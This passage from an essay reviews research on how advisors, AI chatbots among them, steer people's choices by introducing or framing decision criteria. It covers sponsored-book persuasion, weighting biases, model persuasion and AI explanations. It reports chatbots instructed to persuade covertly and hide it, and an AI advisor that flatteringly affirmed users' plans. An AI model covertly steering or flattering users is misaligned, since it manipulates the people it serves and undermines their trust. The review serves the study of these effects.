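| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

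Putting sponsored books first did little by itself, so most of the effect came from what the chatbots wrote. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books had no special merit, and the chatbots must have been able to find something appealing to say about a great many books. However, Salvi and colleagues didn't separate the effect of new criteria from that of other forms of persuasion, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from giving readers considerations they hadn't thought of.

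Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book and the rest took the dollar, with no reliable difference between versions. When participants learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion versions, so most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

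### Why a new criterion gets so much weight

Evidence on how people weight criteria suggests that they often give a new criterion more weight than it deserves, which makes it easier to steer their choices by picking the criteria. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked participants to weight the attributes in decisions with three objectives, which the researchers had divided into three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave an objective significantly more total weight when it was spelled out in more detail. This happened with several methods of eliciting weights, though the effect was somewhat smaller when participants judged whole options instead of weighting each attribute separately.

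One explanation is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* uses this idea to estimate and correct the distortion. If people do this, an advisor could reverse the ranking of the two flats by mentioning quietness. When the renter gives each of the three criteria a third of the weight, A's score falls from 60 to (80 + 40 + 20)/3, or 46.7, and B's rises from 55 to (50 + 60 + 80)/3, or 63.3.

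An advisor working for A's landlord can undo this just by dividing rent into monthly rent, deposit and bills, without disputing anything about the noise. Suppose A scores 80 and B scores 50 on all three.

| Criteria, all with equal weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, commute | 60 | 55 |
| Rent, commute, quietness | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| Monthly rent, deposit, bills, commute, quietness | 60 | 58 |

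Starting from equal weights can change the renter's choice even if she then adjusts them. Suppose that on reflection she would give quietness a weight of 5 per cent, which leaves A ahead. If she starts at a third and moves only halfway towards 5 per cent, she stops at about 19 per cent, well above the roughly 8 per cent at which B takes the lead.

There are reasons to doubt that people always spread weight evenly across attributes. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over large groups tend towards even weights and don't describe individuals. If half a group gives rent 0.9 and commute 0.1, and the other half does the opposite, the average is an even split that nobody chose. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, dividing an attribute could lower its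 weight as well as raise it. The paper attributes this to people's weights mostly reflecting how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they feel about them.

Even then, the renter could still be steered. If she ranks quietness last of three criteria and weights them 3:2:1, quietness gets a sixth of the total weight, and B wins whether she puts rent or commute first. But these experiments varied how a list divided people's objectives, and none had an advisor argue for a criterion that people had overlooked. A renter might be more suspicious of quietness if a stranger raised it in a sales pitch than if it were one line on a form.

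### A new way to read the same record

Past sales can fail to keep an advisor in check even when the criterion is predictive, such as quietness for the investor. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives a theoretical account of why. The persuader cannot change the data, all of which the audience may already know, and only proposes a model, meaning a way of using the data to make predictions. In one example, an estate agent tells buyers that prices in a neighbourhood are high because of the schools. For a buyer who hadn't thought about schools, this is a new predictive criterion.

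In the theory, people adopt the persuader's model if it makes the data at least as likely as their own model does, given what they already believed:

Pr(data | persuader's model, prior beliefs) ≥ Pr(data | own model, prior beliefs)

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an investor who is considering an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor assumes all of them had the same chance of success, θ, and before seeing the record she considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of this exact record is the average of (1 − θ)²θ³ over all those values, which is 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. Her forecast for the sixth company is 4/7, or 57 per cent.

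The persuader replies that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Under this model, the first two companies and the last three have separate chances of success. The probability of the record is the average of (1 − θ)² multiplied by the average of θ³, which is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. The forecast rises to 80 per cent. Since the record is five times as likely under the persuader's model as under the investor's, she adopts it, even if her own model was true.

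The persuader has an unfair advantage here, because he saw the record before deciding where to divide it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the audience doesn't allow for this. They also assume that people cannot think of rival models themselves, have no prior view of which models are plausible, and don't discount what a biased expert tells them. These are strong assumptions, but the main results hold in versions where the audience is more sceptical of biased experts. The theory shows what would follow if people judged explanations by how well they fit the data, but it isn't evidence that people do this.

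It also identifies a limit on persuasion. A model that fits well makes the data unsurprising, which gives people little reason to change their beliefs. Nobody can use one successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Persuaders do best when the true model fits badly, as it does when the data are very random. House prices are probably very random, and an investor with a noisy sales record could find many criteria that seem to explain it.

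Competition between persuaders only partly solves the problem. Rivals push each other towards models that fit the past too well, so the audience learns little from the data. A persuader who wants people to hold correct beliefs may do better with a false model that fits than with the true one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that someone addressing several people is more effective with a private message for each than with one public message, and AI systems are well suited to sending private messages because they can talk to each person separately.

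With a goal criterion, the renter doesn't have even this imperfect test.

### Silence steers too

Somebody always selects the criteria, though. An advisor who doesn't mention the bar also affects the choice, because quietness keeps a weight of zero and the renter takes flat A, which benefits A's landlord. Her first two criteria may themselves have come from a housing site with filters for rent and distance but none for noise. Murray and Häubl say that selectivity is almost inevitable in real recommendation agents, since many products have more attributes than any shopper would answer questions about. If every possible advisor influences the renter, influence alone is not a reason to object to one who mentions the bar.

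A new criterion can do more good than harm even when the advisor stands to gain from it. In the online appendix to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into two parts. One is what a person would gain by replacing her own model with the true one, and the other is the further change from replacing the true model with the persuader's. The same division roughly applies to the renter. If her list left out something important, a biased advisor who exaggerates it may still bring her closer to the right answer than no advisor would.

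A criterion can also be relevant even if the person who raises it has an ulterior motive. Ryan, a critic of Riker's approach, argues that people who habitually look for hidden motives behind policy arguments misunderstand how policy is made and threaten democratic deliberation. Magnuson's colleagues may have been right to care about the Senate's say over treaties, whatever his reason for bringing it up.

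This reply refutes the claim that adding a criterion is always manipulation, but it doesn't follow that all selections are equally fair. Steering is objectionable when the advisor picks a criterion because of the answer it produces. To detect this, one would ask whether the advisor would still have mentioned noise if A had been the quieter flat. A friend who always asks about noise would have, while an advisor paid by B's landlord would have talked about something else.

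The renter can't see this from one conversation, but she can make such steering harder by asking for criteria before she says which flats she is considering. An advisor that doesn't know one of the flats is above a bar can't bring up quietness because of it. This protection is incomplete, because a paid advisor may still know what its client's flats are generally good at. Aina's *Tailored Stories* also studies persuaders who can influence what their audience believes even when they supply interpretations without knowing what it will observe. A researcher with access to the AI system can test for steering more directly by swapping the two flats' noise levels, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the system still brings up quietness.

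## The view that an advisor should argue from reasons the person already holds

One way to stop advisors from steering people through their choice of criteria is to let them argue only from criteria the person already holds. If a renter says she cares about rent and commute, the advisor can correct her figures, work out the totals and argue about how much each criterion should count, but it can't bring up quietness unless she does. The rule rests on the principle that an assistant should serve its user's ends. Supporters can add that she is able to judge arguments made in her own terms, and that people tend to ignore advice that doesn't fit their thinking.

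### Advice from the user's own criteria

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software of this kind for moral choices. Their first example is someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what material it is, or whether anyone recycles the contents of the nearest bin. Her values need no correction, but she lacks information and the time to gather it. The software's advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so users with different principles get different answers. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this because they want to respect people's autonomy as moral judges. In terms of the weighted sum, the user chooses the criteria and weights, and the software scores the options and calculates the totals.

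In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) gives a fuller account of autonomy. A person acts autonomously when she identifies with the values behind her action, after giving them some rational consideration, and has the resolve to act on them. This account supports reflection more than it supports keeping old criteria. A renter who picks a flat for its courtyard without asking herself whether she minds noise would fail this test, but so would a renter who had never thought about why she cares so much about rent.

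To examine the claim that people ignore unwelcome advice, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turned it into a mathematical model. When a person feels confident about a case, she follows her own judgement. When she feels unsure, she follows the AI system with probability r, where

r = 1 − (share of her confident cases in which the system disagrees with her)

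Suppose she is wrong in 40 per cent of the cases she feels unsure about, and the system is wrong in only 10 per cent of them. If it disagrees with her in 30 per cent of her confident cases, r is 0.7, so she follows its advice in 70 per cent of the unsure cases. Her error rate in those cases is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40, or 19 per cent. It would have been 10 per cent if the system had always agreed with her when she was confident. Disagreement therefore leads to more errors later, even when the system is right, because it makes her ignore good advice.

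Amin and colleagues propose switching between two AI models, one trained to match people's confident judgements and the other to be accurate where people are unsure. In their tests, this raised the accuracy of the final decisions by up to 9 per cent compared with a standard model. The first model also copies people's confident mistakes. This does no harm in the mathematics, where a confident person ignores the advice anyway, but a renter might well object to an advisor that agreed with her only so that she would believe it later. The researchers also assumed the effect of disagreement, based on earlier experiments, rather than measuring it. They modelled disagreement about answers, which is only indirectly relevant to unfamiliar reasons.

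Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, measured whether people actually changed their minds. Participants faced dilemmas about allocating kidneys, with recommendations from an AI system whose ethical values were either similar to theirs or different. When the system disagreed with them, participants were more likely to switch if its values were similar. Yet the dissimilar system had the larger effect overall, presumably because it disagreed more often. To take invented figures, if a similar system disagrees in 10 cases out of 100 and participants switch in 40 per cent of those, it changes four decisions. If a dissimilar system disagrees in 50 and participants switch in 20 per cent, it changes ten. So people seem to give less weight to advice based on values unlike their own, but they don't ignore it.

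### Agreeing with a decision and agreeing with its reasons

An advisor can recommend what a person already planned to do but defend it with reasons she doesn't share, or it can start from what she cares about and reach the opposite conclusion. The difference matters most for her next decision. If a renter wants flat A for its low rent and an advisor recommends it for its prestigious address, they agree only by luck, and she can expect poor advice as soon as the prestigious address is also the expensive one.

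In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the value behind it. Their 121 participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about what mattered to them, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other, and saw replies from three AI advisors. The researchers counted the option that fitted a participant's higher-scoring value as the decision they favoured. One advisor matched both the decision and the value, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the value.

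In one dilemma, an exhausted employee must choose between attending a best friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows each advisor's reply for a participant who ranked care for friends above achievement. The last column shows each advisor's share of the choices across all eight dilemmas when participants said whom they would want to ask about a decision like this.

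| What the advisor shared | Advice about the party | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because your friend needs you there | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because keeping commitments under pressure builds your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home, because you are too worn out to be good company and can give her proper attention later | 40% |

The advisor that shared a person's reasons but reached the opposite decision led the fully matching advisor by 8.3 percentage points and the one that matched only the decision by 10.1. This does not clearly support the view that advisors should argue from a person's own reasons. If shared reasons were the attraction, the fully matching advisor should also have clearly beaten the one that matched only the decision, but it led by just 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

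Participants may not have noticed the difference between replies that recommended the same option for different reasons. When the researchers showed pairs of such replies to other people, those people rated the difference at only 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. People may also read reasons less closely once they like the verdict. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a moral verdict from an AI system, with reasoning that sometimes contained a planted error. Agreement with the verdict correlated strongly with trust in the system (0.82), and people who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). However, participants answered the question about errors first, so some may have disagreed with the verdict because they had found a mistake.

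The 2026 study also lacked a fourth advisor that recommended the opposite decision for reasons based on the other value, so the 40 per cent could reflect a preference for the opposite decision itself. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. Since 88 per cent of participants ranked concern for others above personal success, in half of the dilemmas the advisor with shared reasons usually recommended the self-interested option on unselfish grounds. For example, it told a pianist whose friend expects free performances to charge a fee because resentment would damage the friendship. Many people who care about their friends would want to charge anyway, and may have welcomed a considerate reason to do so. The preference for this advisor seemed stronger in those dilemmas.

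Participants then chose advisors for new tasks, such as giving advice about a quarrel, drafting a message to a friend or sending an apology on the participant's behalf. They did not see what any advisor would write, and this time they could refuse all three. The balance between the fully matching advisor and the one that shared only their reasons shifted by 12.9 points towards the full match, although no advisor was reliably ahead. Participants refused all three in 12 per cent of choices about consulting an advisor, 27 per cent about letting one draft and 38 per cent about letting one act.

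The full match led the advisor with only shared reasons by 6.7 points for consulting, 8.9 for drafting and just 1.6 for acting, and none of these leads was reliable. These figures don't fit well with the idea that people want an advisor to share their decisions once it has the power to act. The shift had already appeared while participants kept full control, and it may have come from having to choose an advisor without reading its reply.

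All of this is only indirect evidence about how people respond to new criteria. The "wrong" reasons appealed to values that participants ranked lower, such as achievement, rather than values they had never considered. And Park and colleagues measured which advisor people would choose, not whether they adopted its advice.

### Recommending funds or extending an investor's reasoning

For an experiment on investment decisions, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that started from the user's own reasons (*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*). The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, chose from 31 funds to make a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old investing for about ten years. They made a first version unaided, then revised it twice, once with each of two assistants, in random order.

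One assistant, RecommendAI, suggested funds to add or remove when participants pressed a button. The other, ExtendAI, asked participants to write down their plan and the reasons for it, then returned the text with its comments inserted in bold. Its instructions were to point out blind spots, such as overlaps between funds, without recommending particular ones. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants could ask each for help only once.

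| Result | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on the revision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average number of countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing how the portfolio did | 43% | 67% |
| Gained new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

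With so few participants, each person accounts for almost five percentage points, and the researchers reported no significance tests. The number of countries added also varied so much from person to person that the difference between 2.3 and 3.0 means little. The fall from 86 per cent confident to 43 per cent satisfied with RecommendAI is more striking, and Reicherts and colleagues suggest that it may be a form of over-reliance. But satisfaction also depended on fund prices that the researchers had made up.

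In the interviews, some participants found ExtendAI's comments easier to check because the comments referred to the participants' own plans. One had meant to buy only one of two biotechnology funds, until ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses. Others complained that ExtendAI kept to their own way of doing things. They wanted fresher input, which they were more likely to get from RecommendAI.

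Yet with both assistants, participants tended to ignore suggestions that didn't fit their thinking. The assistants' advice was based on funds' diversification and long-term prospects, and participants who were trying to profit from the latest economic news often disregarded it. One dismissed a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, because everyone seemed to be selling.

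These participants rejected a criterion they weren't using, but it was hardly new to them, since the task had told them to build a diversified portfolio for the long term. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be the only reason people ignore advice. How far they had got with their plans also seemed to matter. Participants who were still deciding said they benefited from ExtendAI's comments, while those with a finished plan got little from them, and some admitted to sticking with what they had already worked out.

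ExtendAI also didn't follow the strict rule, because its designers wanted it to add considerations that users had missed. If it helped, that supports starting from a person's reasons, but not limiting the advice to them.

### How arguing in someone's terms turns into agreeing with them

Some participants treated ExtendAI's comments mainly as reassurance, and one admitted looking for sentences that confirmed the plan. An advisor that argues only in a person's own terms may encourage this. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some with another participant and some with nobody.

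The AI advisor affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors, and participants found its advice more convincing. But the advice had no detectable effect on how much they gave. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI system, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

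When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested a sum, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues attribute the gap between £97 and £36.70 to the model accommodating the user's perspective. A user who wanted an independent view wouldn't have got one, though giving everything away isn't obviously the better answer.

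An advisor can also be mistaken about a person's reasons, and the person may come to share the mistake. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions, then showed them random statements about their moral values and presented these as an AI system's assessment. Participants who read that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour kidney patients with a longer life expectancy. An advisor that begins with "since you care most about rent" may therefore create that preference while appearing to follow it.

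Arguing from a person's own values also does little to prevent steering when those values are broad. For every dilemma in the party study, a language model wrote an argument for each option from each of the two values, and readers could usually tell which value each argument appealed to. An advisor working for B's landlord could do the same with a value such as looking after yourself. Narrower criteria, such as the amount of rent, leave less room for this, because £900 is more than £800 regardless of who is arguing.

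### Asking before adding

The main drawback of the rule is that people leave out much of what matters to them when they state their reasons, as the MBA students did, so advice confined to those reasons leaves it out too. They may not notice the gap. In *Critical or Compliant?*, participants reported an error in 69 per cent of cases where the reasoning contained a contradiction and 66 per cent where it contained invented details, but only 39 per cent where a step was missing. When the reasoning contained no planted error, 16 per cent still reported one. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* makes a related objection to advisors like the one Giubilini and Savulescu describe, which is that people's values change and that people often don't explicitly hold or recognise them.

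Supporters could answer that the renter still holds a reason she has forgotten, so an advisor may remind her of it. But the advisor doesn't know what she has forgotten, and a rule that allows any criterion she might hold excludes little. The rule also allows many new predictive criteria, such as noise for a renter who already values sleep. On this looser reading, it excludes only goal criteria that are really new to her.

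An advisor can avoid some of the guessing by asking. In Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, the advisor could ask before looking for a restaurant whether animal welfare, fair trade or some other ethical criterion should count, and offer the user a range to choose from. Lara would go further and replace the advisor with an assistant that uses dialogue to prepare people to decide for themselves. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes a version by Lara and Deckers in which the assistant asks relevant questions, provides information and points out failures in the user's arguments, but has no ethical view of its own.

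Questions can steer people too. "Would noise bother you?" introduces the criterion as plainly as a recommendation does, and the tent shoppers favoured attributes that a program had only asked about. The advisor could reduce this effect by starting with an open question, such as what the renter disliked about her last flat, then moving on to broad headings like "the building" and "the neighbourhood", and naming specific criteria only at the end. But this takes time. ExtendAI's users spent about eight minutes writing out their reasons, and some found it annoying. People may accept that when choosing a year's lease, but few would for a small purchase such as a kettle.

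Open questions also help only with reasons a person can recall. If the renter has always lived on quiet streets, nothing about her last flat will make her think of noise. The advisor then has to mention noise or let her sign the lease without considering it.

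## Whether people take up a criterion they had not thought of

If the advisor does mention noise, the renter may start to weigh it against rent and commute, or she may agree politely and carry on as before. Two bodies of research on group discussion, both older than modern AI, suggest opposite answers. In one, people respond most to arguments they haven't heard before, while in the other they pay most attention to what everyone in the group already knows.

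### New arguments in a group discussion

Groups often finish a discussion with a more extreme opinion than they started with. For example, people who slightly favoured a risk end up strongly in favour of it. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Persuasive arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, attributes it to what members learn from one another.

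Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the idea with three people choosing between options A and B. There are seven arguments for A and four for B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each person also knows one argument for A that the others don't. Each person therefore starts with five arguments for A against four for B and leans slightly towards A. After they share everything they know, each has seven against four and leans more strongly towards A. Sharing the arguments they all knew makes no difference, because everyone had already taken them into account.

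If the theory is right, a new argument should change minds more than a familiar one, provided that people accept it. In *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) tested this in two studies, using arguments that people had produced about choice dilemmas, in which an imaginary person must choose between a safe option and a riskier, more attractive one. In the first, participants found arguments that were both valid and novel more persuasive than those that were valid but obvious, or novel but weak. In the second, participants read samples of valid arguments, and their attitudes moved in the direction the novel arguments supported rather than the direction the obvious ones supported.

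The attitude study is the stronger of the two, since someone who finds an argument persuasive will probably also call it valid. It is also unusually direct evidence because it compared new reasons with familiar ones. But Vinokur and Burnstein counted an argument as novel if people were unlikely to have considered it already, rather than asking each participant. Their definition also covers both new criteria, such as how a risky career move would affect the person's children, and new facts about old criteria, such as the new employer being short of money.

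Critics of the theory replied that people also shift their opinions because they compare themselves with the rest of the group. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone are enough to cause the shift. This dispute matters less for a renter who consults an AI advisor alone, because she has no group to compare herself with.

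### Facts that only one person knows

The same theory suggests that discussion could overturn a mistaken first impression. Suppose three people all know the same four arguments for B and one of the seven arguments for A, and each knows a different two of the other six for A. Each person then has three arguments for A and four for B, and so leans towards B, although together they know all seven for A. Researchers call this a hidden profile.

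Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to pick the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the others, each member read only two of A's eight positive attributes but all of A's four negative ones, so the group could get all the information only by talking. The researchers told all participants that other members might have information they lacked.

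Of the 18 groups whose members had read all the information, 83 per cent chose A, the best candidate. Of the 38 groups that had to pool their information, only seven (18 per cent) chose A, and all seven happened to include at least two members who favoured A from the start. After discussion, the share of members who privately preferred A fell from 25 to 20 per cent in one version of the task and from 21 to 17 per cent in another.

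Part of the explanation is that unshared facts come up less often. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact only one of them knows has a 30 per cent chance. Members also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. An AI advisor need not have either problem, because its designers can choose what it mentions. New facts can also help once someone mentions them. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports an experiment in which groups of three judged which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how good their decisions were.

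Yet people often hear the missing facts and still don't change their minds. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. People who had started with misleading information hardly ever found the best candidate. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) removed the remaining traces of group discussion and found the same tendency. They estimate that almost half of all groups would fail to find the best option even if their members exchanged everything relevant and coordinated perfectly.

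Their explanation is that people examine information more closely when it counts against their preference, and so find more faults in it. Stanley reports a similar pattern in political reasoning. Participants rated reasons for their own side more favourably, even after the analysis controlled for how novel the reasons were.

Confirmation from other people can help overcome this resistance. In *Social validation in group decision making* (2008), Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had participants choose between two job candidates and then read the record of a discussion with two fictitious colleagues. When the colleagues confirmed a fact that counted against a participant's favourite, that fact had more influence on the participant's judgement. Confirmation made no such difference for facts that supported the favourite. A third experiment, in which each participant discussed the case face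 to face with actors, gave the same result. A renter who likes flat A may therefore accept a new point in its favour without confirmation, but want a second opinion on a claim that it is noisy.

These findings are only indirect evidence about new criteria. The candidates' attributes included their views on university housing and course scheduling, topics students would already have cared about. A member who learned one of these views was usually learning something closer to how a candidate rated on a familiar criterion than to a new criterion.

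### What a listener can judge alone

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, since people may simply welcome new reasons for what they already want to do. Stasser and Titus point out that research on polarisation had assumed that most new arguments favour the side a group already leans towards. In their own experiment, most of the new information opposed that side.

Another possible difference is whether the listener needs to trust the speaker. If an advisor says that noise from a bar would keep the renter awake, she can remember nights when noise kept her awake and judge the argument for herself. A student who hears that a candidate supports longer visiting hours has only one person's word for it. Vinokur and Burnstein expected novelty to help only when people accept the argument, and a claim is harder to accept when the listener can't check it and nobody else has heard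 of it.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people judged information with less bias when the task had a demonstrably right answer, but only if they didn't know which option the other group members preferred. If the same applies to AI advice, a system that tells a renter to take flat B before explaining why might lose some of the benefit of giving reasons the renter can check.

On this account, the renter should need less trust in the advisor to adopt quietness as a goal criterion than the investor would need to adopt it as a predictive one. Both would still have to check that there is a bar downstairs. This is a plausible reading of the two literatures, but neither includes a test of it.

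### A number with nothing to compare it with

Someone can accept a new criterion and still not know how to use it. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some participants saw only one dictionary and others saw both. The table shows the average amount each group was willing to pay.

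| What participants saw | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Both dictionaries | $19 | $27 |

Hsee calls a criterion evaluable when people can tell how good a given value is. People know that a torn cover is a defect, for example, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Someone looking at a single dictionary therefore gives little weight to the number of entries and judges by the cover. Someone comparing two dictionaries can see that one has twice as many entries as the other, and gives the number more weight.

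The number of entries wasn't strictly a new criterion, since participants would have known that a bigger dictionary is more useful. But someone who has never considered a criterion will usually also lack reference points for it. If an advisor says only that the bedroom in flat B measures 35 decibels at night, the renter may give the figure no weight because she can't tell whether that is loud. If the advisor adds that flat A measures 55, or explains what level wakes most sleepers, she can judge the figure and may then count it in her decision.

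Comparison can also give a criterion too much weight. If the flats measured 35 and 36 decibels, the renter would see a difference on the screen that she would probably never hear in bed, since she will live in only one of them. So people who use a criterion more when they compare options aren't necessarily giving it the right weight.

### Investors and estate agents who saw an AI system's reasons

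In two experiments with feature-based explanations, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023, *Expl(AI)ned*) distinguished adopting a criterion from relying on the advice by testing how people decided once they no longer had the advice.

In the first, 607 members of the public played an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or give them to a borrower. The borrower can then keep everything, leaving her with nothing, or repay her so that she ends up with 20. Participants always played the investor, and the borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay. Participants knew only ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and whether the person had older siblings.

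They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while another also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment. Finally, everyone decided again about the first ten borrowers, without help and without knowing they had seen these borrowers before. Nobody learned during the game whether their decisions had been right.

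Bauer and colleagues estimated the weight participants gave each trait from how strongly it predicted their decisions to invest. The table shows the changes in these weights due to the explanations, beyond any effect of the predictions.

| Trait | What the explanations showed | Change in weight while participants saw them | Change afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Much lower chance of repayment | +240% | +149% |
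| Patience | Much higher chance of repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −45% | No reliable change |

Predictions alone had no reliable effect on the weights people used afterwards, so they learned from the explanations, but selectively. Participants had already thought that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely, and they kept the larger weights the explanations suggested for those traits. They had given agreeableness the most weight at the start. They relied on it less while the bars in the explanations showed that it hardly mattered, then went back to relying on it as before.

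The explanations also made participants put about 27 per cent less weight on the prediction itself. They could adopt the system's criteria while relying less on its advice, and in this case that led to less profitable choices. While the system was available, people who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for those who saw only predictions. The gap remained when the system was no longer available (56.5 against 62.7 per cent). Much of the difference came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that one of them would repay, people who had seen explanations refused to invest 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent in the other group.

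In the second experiment, 153 professionals from the German property industry estimated asking prices for real flats. The flats differed only in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party. The experts first used sliders to say how many euros per square metre each attribute added or took away. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI system's predictions, or with predictions and each attribute's contribution in euros. Afterwards they used the sliders again.

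Experts with no help changed their slider settings by an average of 166 euros, and those who saw only predictions changed theirs by 165. Those who also saw explanations changed theirs by 299 euros, mostly in the direction of the explanations. The size of the change depended on whether the explanation agreed with their first belief about whether an attribute raised or lowered the price. The next table shows how many euros of each 100 in the explanation the study's statistical model estimates carried over into the experts' later beliefs.

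| Expert's first belief | Explanation pointed the other way | Explanation pointed the same way |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 30 | 47 |
| Held with low confidence | 34 | 45 |
| Held with high confidence | 15 | 45 |

The difference for low-confidence beliefs was small enough that it could be due to chance. Bauer and colleagues call the overall pattern confirmation bias, arguing that someone who followed the rules of probability would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched her beliefs. That is true only if she is sure how reliable the system is. An expert who isn't sure could reasonably take an explanation that contradicts years of experience as a sign that something is wrong with the system.

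Participants in both experiments could see every trait and attribute from the start, so the results are direct evidence about changed weights and only indirect evidence about new criteria. A person who has never thought about a criterion can't have a confident belief about it, so she may be most like the unsure experts, who learned from explanations whether or not they agreed. She might then resist a new criterion less than a correction to a familiar one. But the new criterion can still count against the option she prefers, and readers of hidden profiles resisted information of that kind. Investors also often disregarded fund advice that didn't fit their thinking, even though they knew the criteria behind it.

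Bauer and colleagues also tested whether the experts would apply what they had learned to another city. Each expert priced one more flat without help, in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters had added about 652 euros per square metre and a low share had subtracted about 613. The experts' average estimates for Chemnitz were as follows.

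| Help the experts had received earlier | District with few Green voters | District with many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Among experts who had seen explanations, average estimates for the two kinds of district differed by almost 3,000 euros per square metre, more than twice the difference they had seen in the west. Each expert priced only one flat in Chemnitz, so these averages are noisy, and the evidence is weaker for the districts with many Green voters. But the effect came mainly from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. Like the tent shoppers who kept favouring the attributes a program had asked about, they kept using a criterion after the advice had stopped. They also used it in a market where they had no evidence from the system that it applied,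 although their estimates were not reliably less accurate than the other experts'.

### How many claims an advisor can make

Besides displaying weights, a chatbot can explain why a consideration matters, answer objections and try another argument if the first one fails. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of about 14 minutes and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader shifted opinions relative to an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI systems shifted them. The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters comes from the experiment with those debaters,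 while the other leads use the AI systems' average across three experiments.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
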